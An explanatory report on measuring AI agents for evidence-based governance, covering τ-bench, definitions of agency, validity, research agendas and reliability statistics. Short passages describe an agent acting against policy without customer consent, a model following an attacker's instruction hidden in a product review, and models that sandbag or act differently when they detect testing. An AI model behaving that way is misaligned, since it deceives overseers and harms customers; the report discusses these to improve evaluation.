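# A Research Roadmap for Measuring AI Agents in Support of Evidence-Based Governance

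## What an AI agent is and what measuring one involves

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software and tools that let it take a series of actions toward a goal with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot that explains a shop's refund rules, an agent can look up the order, check it against those rules and send the money back. Companies already use agents for customer service, programming and research, and governments are working out what to require of them. To do so, governments need evaluations, which are planned procedures for finding out what an AI system can do, tends to do or causes. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) called for a research roadmap on evaluating agents because many existing evaluation practices developed around static or narrow models and suit agents badly.

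The US government describes agents similarly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the national standards agency NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, defines "SI agents" as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously carry out actions in service of a specified goal. It describes them as typically consisting of at least one generative model and scaffolding software that equips it with tools. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which replaces "AI" in US federal documents under an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now.

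### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a miniature online shop with records of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a written policy on cancellations, returns and exchanges. A second language model plays the customer. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot do both. The model playing Davis has instructions, which the agent never sees, to find out how much each option would save and choose the one that saves more.

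The agent receives its goal in two parts, the policy at the start and Davis's request during the conversation. At each turn the model produces either a message to the customer or a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to put into it. A successful run might begin with a call to the function that finds a customer by name and postcode. Ordinary software runs the call against the database and adds the result, a customer number, to the text the model uses to produce its next output. Further calls fetch the order and the prices of other beds and chairs. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent reports both figures, gets Davis's agreement, and calls the return function with the order number, the item number and the card to credit. This call changes the order's status to "return requested".

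The agent may never produce a separate plan. In one set-up, Yao and colleagues had the model write out some reasoning before each action, and in another it gave only the action. A program does the scoring, without a human judge, by checking that the final database matches the only correct one and that both amounts appear in the agent's messages to the customer.

That refund involves five parts. The model is the trained network, which turns text into more text and cannot access a shop's records on its own. The scaffold is the software that gives the model instructions and memory and runs it in a loop. Here it supplies the policy, keeps the history, passes along tool calls and stops the run after 30 actions. Tools are the functions the agent can call; the shop has 15, seven of which change its records. The environment is everything the tools read or change, and the user is the real or simulated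 person whose request the agent handles.

Changing an agent's model, scaffold or environment usually changes its score. Yao and colleagues' scores date from June 2024 and only the comparisons between them matter now, though researchers still use the test's successor, for instance in *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026). The agent solved 61 per cent of the shop tasks with GPT-4o as its model and 20 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same GPT-4o agent solved 35 per cent of the tasks in a simulated airline, which has more intricate rules. In a separate comparison, deleting the written policy from the model's instructions, which changes only the scaffold, cut the airline score from 33 to 11 per cent. The same deletion lowered the score by about four points in the shop, where the rules are close to common sense.

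The customer's phrasing also affects the results. When Yao and colleagues repeated a task, they kept the database and Davis's instructions identical and set the agent's randomness to zero, so most of the variation probably came from how the simulated customer worded its messages. Even so, the GPT-4o agent's chance of getting a shop task right eight times out of eight was below 25 per cent. *CAST* (2026) uses a later variant of the test that gives the simulated customers different personas, to measure how well agents handle a wider range of behaviour.

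The effect of tools is less clear-cut. An extra "think" function, which Yao and colleagues added to some agents, did not raise scores. But what a tool checks for itself matters a good deal. The shop's software rejects a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, whereas the airline's booking function leaves the agent to work out how many bags the passenger must pay for. Writing the baggage rules into the function would remove a class of errors without changing the model. GPT-4o's score of 61 per cent therefore applies to the model in a particular scaffold, with particular tools, in this shop, with this simulated customer.

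### Why "agentic" has no agreed definition

A thermostat is harder to classify than the refund agent. It senses a room and acts on it, so it arguably meets the definition in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists this definition alongside six others. One requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Another includes only systems that run on language models.

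Companies that sell agents also define them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model itself directs the process and the use of tools. A fixed script that consults a model at three points and then issues a refund would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Governments have not settled on a definition either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), which reviews 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents, quotes Singapore's January 2026 framework, whose drafters acknowledged "no consensus on what defines an agent".

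The meaning of "agent" is unsettled, partly because computer scientists have used the word in different ways since the 1970s. Lassiter and Bent point out that researchers may therefore evaluate very different systems under one name, and readers then compare scores that have little to do with each other.

A rule-maker may still want a yes-or-no test for whether a system is an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) draws on one such test, which has six properties: a goal, perception, action, a repeated cycle of perceiving and acting, adaptation to feedback, and a defined stopping condition. A checklist like this helps a company tell whether a rule applies to it. But a refund agent and an agent that trades shares would both have all six properties, so the checklist doesn't help decide which needs closer supervision. Tabassi and colleagues add that a definition fitted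 to today's systems will become outdated. They prefer to treat agency as a spectrum and describe systems along several dimensions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version has four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Their two most different examples are AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and a Waymo self-driving car.

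| Dimension | What it rates | AlphaGo | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the system acts without outside direction | 3: chooses its moves alone, but people start and end games | 4: drives without human control, with remote monitoring and occasional help |
| Efficacy | How much it can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is | 1: affects only a simulated game | 4: acts in real traffic, often irreversibly |
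| Goal complexity | How far it must break a goal down and balance the pieces | 2: one goal, reached by a complex sequence of moves | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort while planning a route |
| Generality | How wide a range of tasks it can handle | 1: Go only | 2: driving and navigation |

AlphaGo gets the lower profile despite playing Go at a superhuman level, because the scales mostly rate a system's scope for action. This is useful to regulators, who have little reason to worry about skill at Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose matching oversight to the level, with periodic review at autonomy level 1 and perhaps continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent, at level 4. They also warn that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, so each deployment would need its own rating.

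The scheme has gaps in how it rates efficacy, which depends on the agent's degree of impact and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. A refund agent that writes directly to a live payment system fits none of these environments well, since the money is real, no person stands in between, and the agent handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had similar difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools, and gave it a 3 as a mostly mediated system with some direct reach. They call these levels heuristics and leave it to others to turn them into measurements.

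Other researchers use different sets of dimensions. Lassiter and Bent use five, including learning and adaptation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave out. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) uses four, including the complexity of the environment. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores seven, once for periods when the system is working on a user's task and again for periods when it is idle. The disagreement over what counts as an agent has thus partly become a disagreement over which dimensions to use. This disagreement is milder, because two people who disagree about whether a script is "really" an agent can still agree that it has less autonomy than a Waymo car.

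### Four objects of measurement

A profile describes what kind of system an agent is. Finding out how the agent behaves is a separate task, and people who ask whether it is "good" or "safe" may mean any of four things.

An agent's capability is what it *can do*. One correct refund for Davis shows that the agent can do the task. For some purposes the best of many attempts is the right measure, since anyone who can reliably check the results, whether a programmer checking code or a criminal, can discard nine failures and keep the tenth attempt.

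How dependably the agent does it is a separate matter, as the drop from 61 per cent to below 25 per cent over eight runs shows. Dependability matters to a shop because it cannot discard nine botched refunds and keep only the tenth. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the same customer-service tasks for studying dependability, because they have explicit rules on refunds and change fees, and researchers can measure how well an agent follows them.

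Measuring an agent also involves looking at what it *tends to do unasked*. Suppose it returns the bottle without waiting for Davis to agree. The policy forbids this, but the run would count as a success because the final database is correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant actions that break an operator's policies, controls or security measures when neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them. A test that checks only whether the task got done can miss such behaviour.

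Finally, evaluators can measure what the agent's *use causes*: whether customers get their money sooner, whether fraud rises, and what happens to the staff who used to handle returns. These effects depend on people and organisations as much as on software, and measuring them requires a comparison with what would have happened without the agent. In November 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It covers one such comparison, uplift, which is the difference that access to AI makes to what people achieve.

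The decision determines which of these matters. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the most dangerous thing it can do and what it tends to do when its instructions leave it room. A deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, has a narrower concern. A shop deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds without a clerk's approval needs to know how dependable the agent is with the shop's own policy and customers. At 10,000 returns a month, an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time still mishandles 100, and the shop has to work out what those errors cost and whether anyone would notice them.

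Regulators may need evidence about all four. An agent's capability and unasked behaviour can help them decide whether to require tests before release, and its dependability can help them decide whether an industry such as banking should keep a human in the approval chain. Only evidence about effects can show whether a rule did any good once in force.

### Evidence-based governance and its timing problem

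Evidence-based governance means making and revising rules according to systematic evidence about risks, benefits and the effects of the rules. Suppose a regulator wants a person to approve every refund above a certain threshold. Error rates for large and small refunds would help the regulator set the threshold. A year later, the regulator would check whether the approvers catch mistakes or simply approve everything, and change the threshold or drop the rule accordingly.

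The difficulty is timing, because rules take years, evaluations take weeks to months, and new models arrive every few months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. Shared evaluation methods have also been slow to develop. Governments set up an international network of AI institutes in 2024, and it completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

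Evaluators have little time with a model before its release. A US order of June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. A month is long enough for automatic tests, which can also be inexpensive; one pass through the shop tasks cost Yao and colleagues about $200. It is tight for an experiment that has to recruit people and compare their work with and without an agent, and nobody can observe ordinary use of a product before it is on sale. Evidence about effects therefore tends to arrive after evidence about capability, often when the developer has already replaced the model and the deployer has rebuilt the scaffold. Policymakers must then judge whether a finding about the old agent applies to the new one. Findings about people, such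 as how carefully a clerk reads the fortieth approval request of the day, will probably stay valid longer than test scores.

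## What the published research agendas ask for

The call for a research roadmap came out of a workshop on 14 October 2025. More than 40 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society met at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, or joined online. Brookings hosted the workshop with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, as the first in a series. In a summary published on 24 April 2026, Tabassi and colleagues place agents at a "Wright Brothers" stage, impressive in controlled demonstrations but not nearly reliable enough for sustained use.

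They also announced two more workshops, one at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2026 and one at Berkeley in the autumn. It is unclear whether either took place as planned. Krishnan is research director of AIMSEC, an AI measurement centre at Carnegie Mellon that NIST set up in 2024 with a $6 million award. The centre held a seminar on evaluating and governing agentic AI on 4 May 2026, which roughly fits the date of the spring workshop. On 22 and 23 October it held a workshop on agent evaluation with Microsoft Research, planned for 120 people. AIMSEC does not link either event to the Brookings series.

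The roadmap does not seem to be out yet. Brookings' web page for the series, *Agentic AI Evaluation*, still listed it as a future target in August 2026. The closest substitute is the April brief's list of 15 research topics, which Tabassi and colleagues sort into three layers: the technical foundations of agents, their impacts and deployment, and their governance. Most topics get a short paragraph that ends with a call for research. The brief rarely specifies what would count as a finished answer, which is worth working out for each topic.

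### Technical foundations

Psychologists, political scientists and doctors have long measured qualities that nobody can observe directly. They check whether a test measures the quality it is meant to (construct validity), whether it covers all of that quality (content validity), and whether it predicts what happens outside the test (predictive validity). Tabassi and colleagues want evaluators of agents to adopt these methods instead of inventing their own. For a test of refund agents, that would mean a written case with evidence for each kind of validity. The evidence might show that the tasks include disputed charges as well as simple returns, and that shops whose agents score higher make fewer mistakes with real refunds.

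Automatic tests use simulated customers in place of real ones. Tabassi and colleagues consider the current simulations poor proxies because human behaviour is hard to reduce to a probabilistic model. Researchers could measure how poor they are by running the same agent with real and simulated customers, then publishing how much the results differ and for which customers the simulation fails. Tabassi and colleagues are also open to tests that don't use simulated people.

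An agent with memory may treat a customer whose returns it has handled for a year differently from a newcomer with an identical claim, and a single score would not show this difference. Evaluators would need to report how much results vary across users after weeks or months of use, including how the agent treats the people it serves worst.

Long tasks are hard to evaluate because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can never recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step task almost never. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so this arithmetic cannot replace a measurement. Tabassi and colleagues describe agents that work for hours at a time, and cite projections of week-long operation within a few years. Testing such an agent over its full run would take a week for each result. Researchers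 would therefore benefit from a way to estimate a week's reliability from much shorter tests, checked against some real week-long runs.

Agents will also increasingly deal with one another. A shop's refund agent might negotiate with a customer's shopping agent while a bank's fraud agent watches the payment, and all three could pass their own tests yet get stuck reversing each other's actions. Tabassi and colleagues ask how to evaluate one agent inside such a network, and how to detect behaviour that emerges only from the network as a whole. They expect that monitoring after release will be the only way to detect some of it. A 2026 Brookings workshop in Paris on governing these networks also led to a Cooperative AI Foundation memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*. A complete answer for evaluators would include such a threshold, such as the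 size or degree of connection at which a network needs its own tests.

The last technical topic is security. Tabassi and colleagues ask whether strength in one layer of a system can make up for weakness in another, and how a weakness spreads between layers. For example, if a model follows instructions that an attacker hid in a product review, a payment tool that refuses any card outside the customer's profile may still prevent a theft. With full answers to these questions, a deployer could predict the weaknesses of the whole system from tests of its parts, and would not have to repeat every simulated attack after replacing the model.

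### Impacts and deployment

Predictive validity appears again in this layer, as a topic of its own. Tabassi and colleagues want tests with unfamiliar environments, workflows and users, to see whether an agent's skill carries over. The ideal result would be a statement such as "agents with this score make two to four errors per 1,000 refunds in shops that the test's designers had never seen". Tabassi and colleagues point out that if scores do not predict behaviour in use, it is an open question what evidence could support a certificate.

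Tabassi and colleagues want separate tests for health care, finance and critical infrastructure, each designed with experts in that field. But the better a test fits one hospital, the less its results apply to another. A finished protocol would need a common core for comparison and a part that local staff can adapt.

Evaluators need to measure human control once agents act faster than people can review their actions. Tabassi and colleagues want them to assess interfaces, alerts and decision-support tools as well as the agent. For example, a shop would benefit from knowing how many refund requests a clerk can check in an hour before starting to miss errors, and how much a better alert raises that number.

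Organisational readiness is how prepared an employer is to bring in an agent. Most organisations divide work among specialists, and bringing in an agent may mean merging jobs and redesigning procedures. Tabassi and colleagues regard this as a management problem as much as a technical one. Researchers could develop an assessment for companies to take before they deploy an agent, then validate it by tracking whether low scorers had more trouble afterwards. Tabassi and colleagues also want to measure what the reorganisation costs and how it affects staff over time.

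Economic and societal effects are the broadest of the 15 topics. The brief suggests borrowing methods from economics, sociology and organisational theory, but gives little other detail. No single study could cover the whole topic, so a realistic goal is a regular series of estimates for particular industries, each with a comparison group that did not use agents.

The environmental topic is much easier to specify. Agents that reason at length and plan far ahead can use substantially more resources than simpler models, and companies report little about this. They could publish the energy used per completed task alongside the price and success rate. This figure would include the energy used in failed attempts, so if an agent succeeded on its fifth attempt, all five would count.

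### Governance and accountability

When an agent sends money to the wrong person, the loss could fall on the developer, the deployer, the platform or the user. Tabassi and colleagues ask how to divide responsibility among them, and whether new legal theories or statutes are needed. Courts and legislatures will have to answer these questions, because experiments can't determine who ought to pay. Measurement can help by showing which of the four could most easily have prevented the error.

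Investigating such an error requires records. Tabassi and colleagues want logs that cover an agent's actions, the alternatives it considered and its reasons, without overwhelming the human reviewer with detail. Brookings lists several levels at which to record this information: the model's written reasoning, its tool calls, and "cognitive logs", which describe the agent in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The alternatives may be the hardest to obtain. In one of τ-bench's set-ups, the refund agent acted without writing any reasoning, so a log of such a run would contain no alternatives. Researchers could test a log format by planting faults in an agent and timing how long investigators take to find the causes from the logs alone.

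Finally, Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain the organisations that evaluate and audit agents, and they call for experiments with other funding models. A useful study would compare, for example, fees from developers with a levy on the industry, to see how much testing each pays for and how freely testers can publish unfavourable results.

### Partnership on AI's twelve questions

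Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include companies, universities and civil society groups, published its own agenda, *Preparing for AI Agent Governance*, on 30 September 2025, two weeks before the Brookings workshop. Pratt and Khan (2025) start from what a policymaker needs to know. They pose 12 questions, broken down into 45 narrower ones, under three headings: foundational understanding, impact assessment and intervention evaluation.

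The questions on foundational understanding are how agents differ from existing AI systems, which laws and policies already apply to them, and how different jurisdictions are responding. Answering these questions requires mostly legal and policy analysis and little measurement.

Impact assessment depends almost entirely on measurement. Pratt and Khan ask how people are likely to access and use agents, how significant the benefits and risks might be, and where the market will correct problems without government help. The market question has no counterpart in the Brookings brief, and its answer could make some rules unnecessary. If customers leave a shop whose agent botches refunds, the shop has a reason to fix the agent. But customers can't react to errors they never see, such as a refund that is slightly too small. A researcher could compare how quickly companies fix visible and invisible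 errors, and a regulator could then concentrate on the invisible ones.

Under intervention evaluation, Pratt and Khan go through five groups of policy tools:

- sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, and similar schemes to enable innovation
- visibility, documentation and monitoring after release
- infrastructure to support the governance of agents
- licensing, audits and assurance
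- measures on the supply and demand sides to encourage beneficial adoption

Monitoring and audits consist largely of measurement, so these questions overlap with the brief's topics on logging and field tests. But Pratt and Khan mostly ask how policymakers might implement each tool. Determining whether a tool works once it is in place requires separate evidence, such as error rates before and after an audit requirement takes effect.

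Partnership on AI recommends beginning with monitoring, sandboxes and testbeds, as part of its advice to gather evidence before writing prescriptive rules.

### Singapore and Stanford

Two agendas from 2026 add problems that Brookings and Partnership on AI largely leave out. The larger, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out of a conference in Singapore on 18 and 19 May and drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It covers technical research but not policy research, and groups its priorities into seven policy areas. For one of these, "AI agents in the economy", it calls for benchmarks that better reflect real-world reliability, defences against hidden instructions, ways to monitor and interrupt a running agent, adversarial tests of several agents together, and infrastructure for tracing an action back to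 a particular agent.

The most important addition concerns loss of control. Casper and Mindermann ask for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Such a model might understate its harmful abilities (called sandbagging) or conceal that its goals differ from what its developers intended. Tabassi and colleagues do not discuss this problem, although it affects much of their list. For example, a more realistic imitation shop would not help if the agent could still tell it was an imitation and followed the refund policy there but not with real customers.

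Casper and Mindermann also distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that nobody is applying. They judge the science on child safety and image-based abuse to be comparatively mature, and see the main obstacles as a lack of standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A funder who read only a list of research questions might pay for new methods when the main need is for companies to use existing ones.

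The other agenda is academic and much narrower. Stanford AIMS's *AI Measurement Science* is the call for papers for a workshop in San Francisco on 9 October 2026. Its organisers start from assumptions behind conventional benchmarks that don't hold for agents. One is that observations are independent, but an agent that looks up the wrong order at the start will probably get every later step wrong too. Another is that the model is passive, but developers optimise their models against known tests. A third is that the quality being measured stays the same, but a shop's policy, products and customers keep changing. The organisers asked for statistical methods that can handle each of these problems, including leaderboards that developers have no incentive to game. They also ran a competition to predict models' responses from a few observations, a small version of the brief's problem of predicting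 behaviour in use.

Brookings, Singapore and Stanford all call for a closer link between tests and ordinary use, but their agreement is not fully independent because some of the same people were involved. Tabassi co-wrote the Brookings brief, contributed to the Singapore document and was an invited speaker at the Stanford workshop. Rebecca Finlay and Madhulika Srikumar, both from Partnership on AI, also contributed to the Singapore document.

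### A roadmap or a list of questions

A roadmap should list what people don't know and also help someone with a limited budget decide what to do next. Some research agendas distinguish between a roadmap and a list of questions. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), a security agenda that Schmidt Sciences wrote with the research institute RAND and the company Palo Alto Networks, is intended as an "actionable roadmap" with clear tasks instead of a catalogue of questions.

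Five features make an agenda usable in this way. It ranks its questions by importance, so that a funder who can afford three studies knows which to fund. It also sets the order in which to study them, because some answers depend on others. It estimates costs, names who will do the work, and ties each question to a decision that the answer could change.

| | Tabassi and colleagues | Pratt and Khan | Casper and Mindermann | Stanford AIMS |
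|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Technology, impacts and governance of agents | Policy on agents | Technical safety of general-purpose AI, including agents | Theory and methods of AI measurement |
| Size | 15 topics | 12 questions, 45 sub-questions | Priorities in seven policy areas | Three challenges |
| Ranked? | No | Partly: monitoring, sandboxes and testbeds first | Within each area, but not between areas | No |
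| Ordered in time? | No | Partly: evidence before prescriptive rules | No schedule | No |
| Costed? | No, despite a warning that evaluation is expensive | No figures in the summary | No figures in the policy summary | No |
| Names who does the work? | Broad groups only | Broad groups only | Broad groups only | Anyone who submits a paper |
| Tied to decisions? | In general terms | To types of policy, such as audits and licences | To policy areas and risk thresholds | No |

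None of the four has all five features. This is hardly a criticism of the Stanford organisers, who were inviting papers, or of Tabassi and colleagues, who were summarising a workshop and calling for a roadmap. Partnership on AI, however, does describe its paper as a roadmap. Large groups also have good reason to produce lists. A hundred contributors can agree that every topic matters far more easily than they can agree on which to postpone, and a ranking made too early could divert money from a problem that turns out to be urgent.

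Some of the ordering seems fairly uncontroversial, though. Months of real conversations are expensive, so evaluators testing an agent's memory over that period will be tempted to use simulated customers. They should first find out how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. A study of why agents fail in use needs adequate logs, so work on logging has to begin before the failures that researchers hope to explain.

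Government plans are better at naming who is responsible. In slides from March 2026, NIST listed assigned tasks that included convening meetings at least twice a year on how to build AI evaluations, and measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in particular fields. In April, NIST listed measurement research among its current work on agents, alongside a new standards initiative. It is also still collecting questions, and has asked engineers, safety teams and compliance officers to describe their measurement problems and the gaps in existing methods.

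The link to a decision is probably the most useful of the five features because it shortens the list of things to measure. MLCommons (2025), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, asked its community which evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. Representatives of 34 organisations attended the resulting meeting. Someone making that decision needs to know how dependable the agent is, how well its payment tools resist attack, and how many requests the clerks can check. The agent's effect on national employment is less urgent for them, although a legislator planning a retraining programme would put it first.

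The link is often missing for decisions about a single action by a running agent. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) reviewed 24 sources on evaluating, governing and running agents. They found that evaluation research shows whether outcomes were good and governance frameworks set out what should happen, but neither identifies the point at which a rule applies to a specific action. They suggest asking four things about any rule: whether software can observe the action in time, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether there is still time to step in, and whether anyone can reconstruct what happened afterwards. A rule that a clerk must approve refunds above $100 does well on all four, since the amount is in the tool call before any money moves. A rule that agents must treat customers fairly is too vague to automate, so researchers would first have to establish what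 counts as evidence of unfair treatment.

Turning one of the brief's topics into a roadmap entry need not take long. For human control, the decision might be whether banks must have a person approve agents' large payments. The regulator would need to know how many requests an hour a reviewer can check reliably, which researchers can measure by adding known errors to the queue. The entry would name the regulator commissioning the study, the university and bank carrying it out, the budget, and a deadline some months before the regulator has to decide.

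## What makes a measurement of an agent sound

A company that wants an agent to check and pay suppliers' invoices without a clerk approving each payment needs evidence that the agent is safe to do this work unattended. Safety is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. Other examples are personality in psychology and a country's level of democracy in political science.

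### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the broadest of the three kinds of validity that Tabassi and colleagues want evaluators to borrow. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat it as the overall question, and content and predictive validity as two of the things to examine in answering it.

Measuring an agent starts with defining the property to be measured. In accounts payable, "safe" might mean that the agent pays no invoice it should have refused and never changes a supplier's bank details without confirmation. Scoring only the final payment would miss part of this, because an agent can get the outcome right while bypassing security policies or skipping a required confirmation, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns.

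Two statistical checks, convergent and discriminant validity, then help. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they were the core of construct validity when the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl set out the idea in 1955. Convergent validity means different measures of one construct agree, so an agent's safety score should match what auditors find when they read its logs. Discriminant validity means the score does not simply follow a measure of something else. If agents' safety scores rise and fall with their mathematics and coding scores, the safety test is probably measuring general ability. A political scientist would have the same worry about a democracy index that tracked national income more closely than it tracked other democracy indices.

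Content validity is the degree to which a test covers what it is meant to measure. A democracy index that counted only elections would miss the courts and the press. An accounts payable test of only tidy invoices would miss duplicates, part-deliveries and e-mails from fraudsters posing as a supplier with a new bank account. Random sampling from the company's own invoices solves only part of this problem. If fraud affects one invoice in 10,000, a random sample of 500 will probably contain no fraudulent invoices, even though fraud may cause most of the losses. The testers therefore need a random sample to estimate the ordinary error rate and a separate, deliberately chosen set of rare, dangerous cases.

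Employers check the predictive validity of an aptitude test by comparing applicants' scores with their performance a year into the job. An equivalent check for agents would be to test several, run each in a real office with a clerk checking every payment, and see whether those with higher scores made fewer errors. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes ranking agents by a similar measure, the correlation between their rank on a test and their rank outside it. Patel notes that competitions with a public and a hidden set of tasks have shown that ranks can change between the two. Even with a stable ranking, the company would not know whether it could run an agent without a clerk, because the best of ten agents may still make too many mistakes.

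### What reviews of benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues conducted the largest review of validity in AI benchmarks. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then coded the papers. Of the 445, 78 per cent defined the quality being measured, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted this generously, accepting, for example, a suggestion that the design reflected what users want. Thirty-one per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the closest the review comes to assessing predictive validity. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

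These percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them coded. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most of it predates the spread of agents. In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 papers specifically on agents, from January 2023 to April 2025. Of these, 83 per cent reported technical measures such as accuracy or speed. Only 30 per cent reported economic measures such as cost savings, and 30 per cent reported human measures such as trust, with some overlap. Just 5 per cent followed anything over time, so a company would find little in this literature about whether an agent that pays invoices well in March still does so in September.

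Two papers suggest that the gap persists. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used set-ups for testing agents and found no usable assessment of the step that turns an agent's work into a score. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) concludes that benchmark designers rarely check their tests against the real outcomes the tests are supposed to represent.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tested discriminant validity directly, using data from a leaderboard with 12 benchmarks. Four of these were "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid work, including banking tasks from the τ-bench family. The main results use the 96 model configurations, out of 421, that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying qualities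 that could explain such correlations. One general factor was enough under a rule fixed in advance, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

A second analysis gave a different answer. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11, using either one general index or three factors. The three factors did slightly better with the linear methods that fitted best, reducing squared error by 0.037 where a benchmark's total variance is about 1, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The small advantage also appeared for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about economic skill in particular.

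So a company choosing an agent learns little from a high score on an economic benchmark beyond what the general ranking already showed. Zhu also predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, so the study cannot show whether any benchmark predicts errors in a finance office.

### Counting successes and failures

A valid test can still be too short. If an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row, which researchers call pass^8, is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. The chance of at least one success in eight runs, pass@8, is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost 100 per cent. A company with eight invoices to pay cares about pass^8. To have a 99 per cent chance of paying all eight correctly, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.87 per cent on each.

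An average also hides how failures are spread across tasks. One agent might have a 90 per cent chance of success on every invoice, while another always handles nine types of invoice correctly and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90 per cent if the types are equally common. The company could send the tenth type to a clerk and let the second agent handle the rest, but it couldn't separate out the first agent's failures this way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures this difference with a consistency score of (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1.

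Even if an agent never fails in testing, the company still needs to know how high its failure rate could be. If the true rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − f)^n = 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Errors a month at that rate, on 10,000 payments |
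|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 0.1 |

If one of n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 4,700 runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an industrial safety standard whose strictest level, matched by the last row of the table, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Testing alone is unlikely to show that an agent meets that level. A company worried about rare but ruinous payments would do better to limit them by other means, such as capping the amount the payment software will accept.

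All of this assumes independent runs on cases drawn at random from the work the agent will do. Running one invoice 3,000 times shows how often the agent fails on that invoice, but not how often it fails on an invoice in another currency. If testers run each of T tasks K times, the variance of the average success rate is B/T + W/(TK), where B is the variance of the true success rate between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term. Thirty random invoices, each run 100 times without error, also make 3,000 clean runs, but the agent could still fail every time on almost 10 per cent of the company's invoices, because the sample contains only 30 different ones.

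Even different invoices may not be independent. If the agent misreads one supplier's template, it will probably misread every invoice from that supplier, so 3,000 invoices from 40 suppliers provide less evidence than 3,000 independent invoices would. Benchmarks have a further weakness because their tasks are not drawn at random from the work that matters; *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) calls them a convenience sample. Earlier error-free runs also provide less evidence whenever the company changes the model or scaffold.

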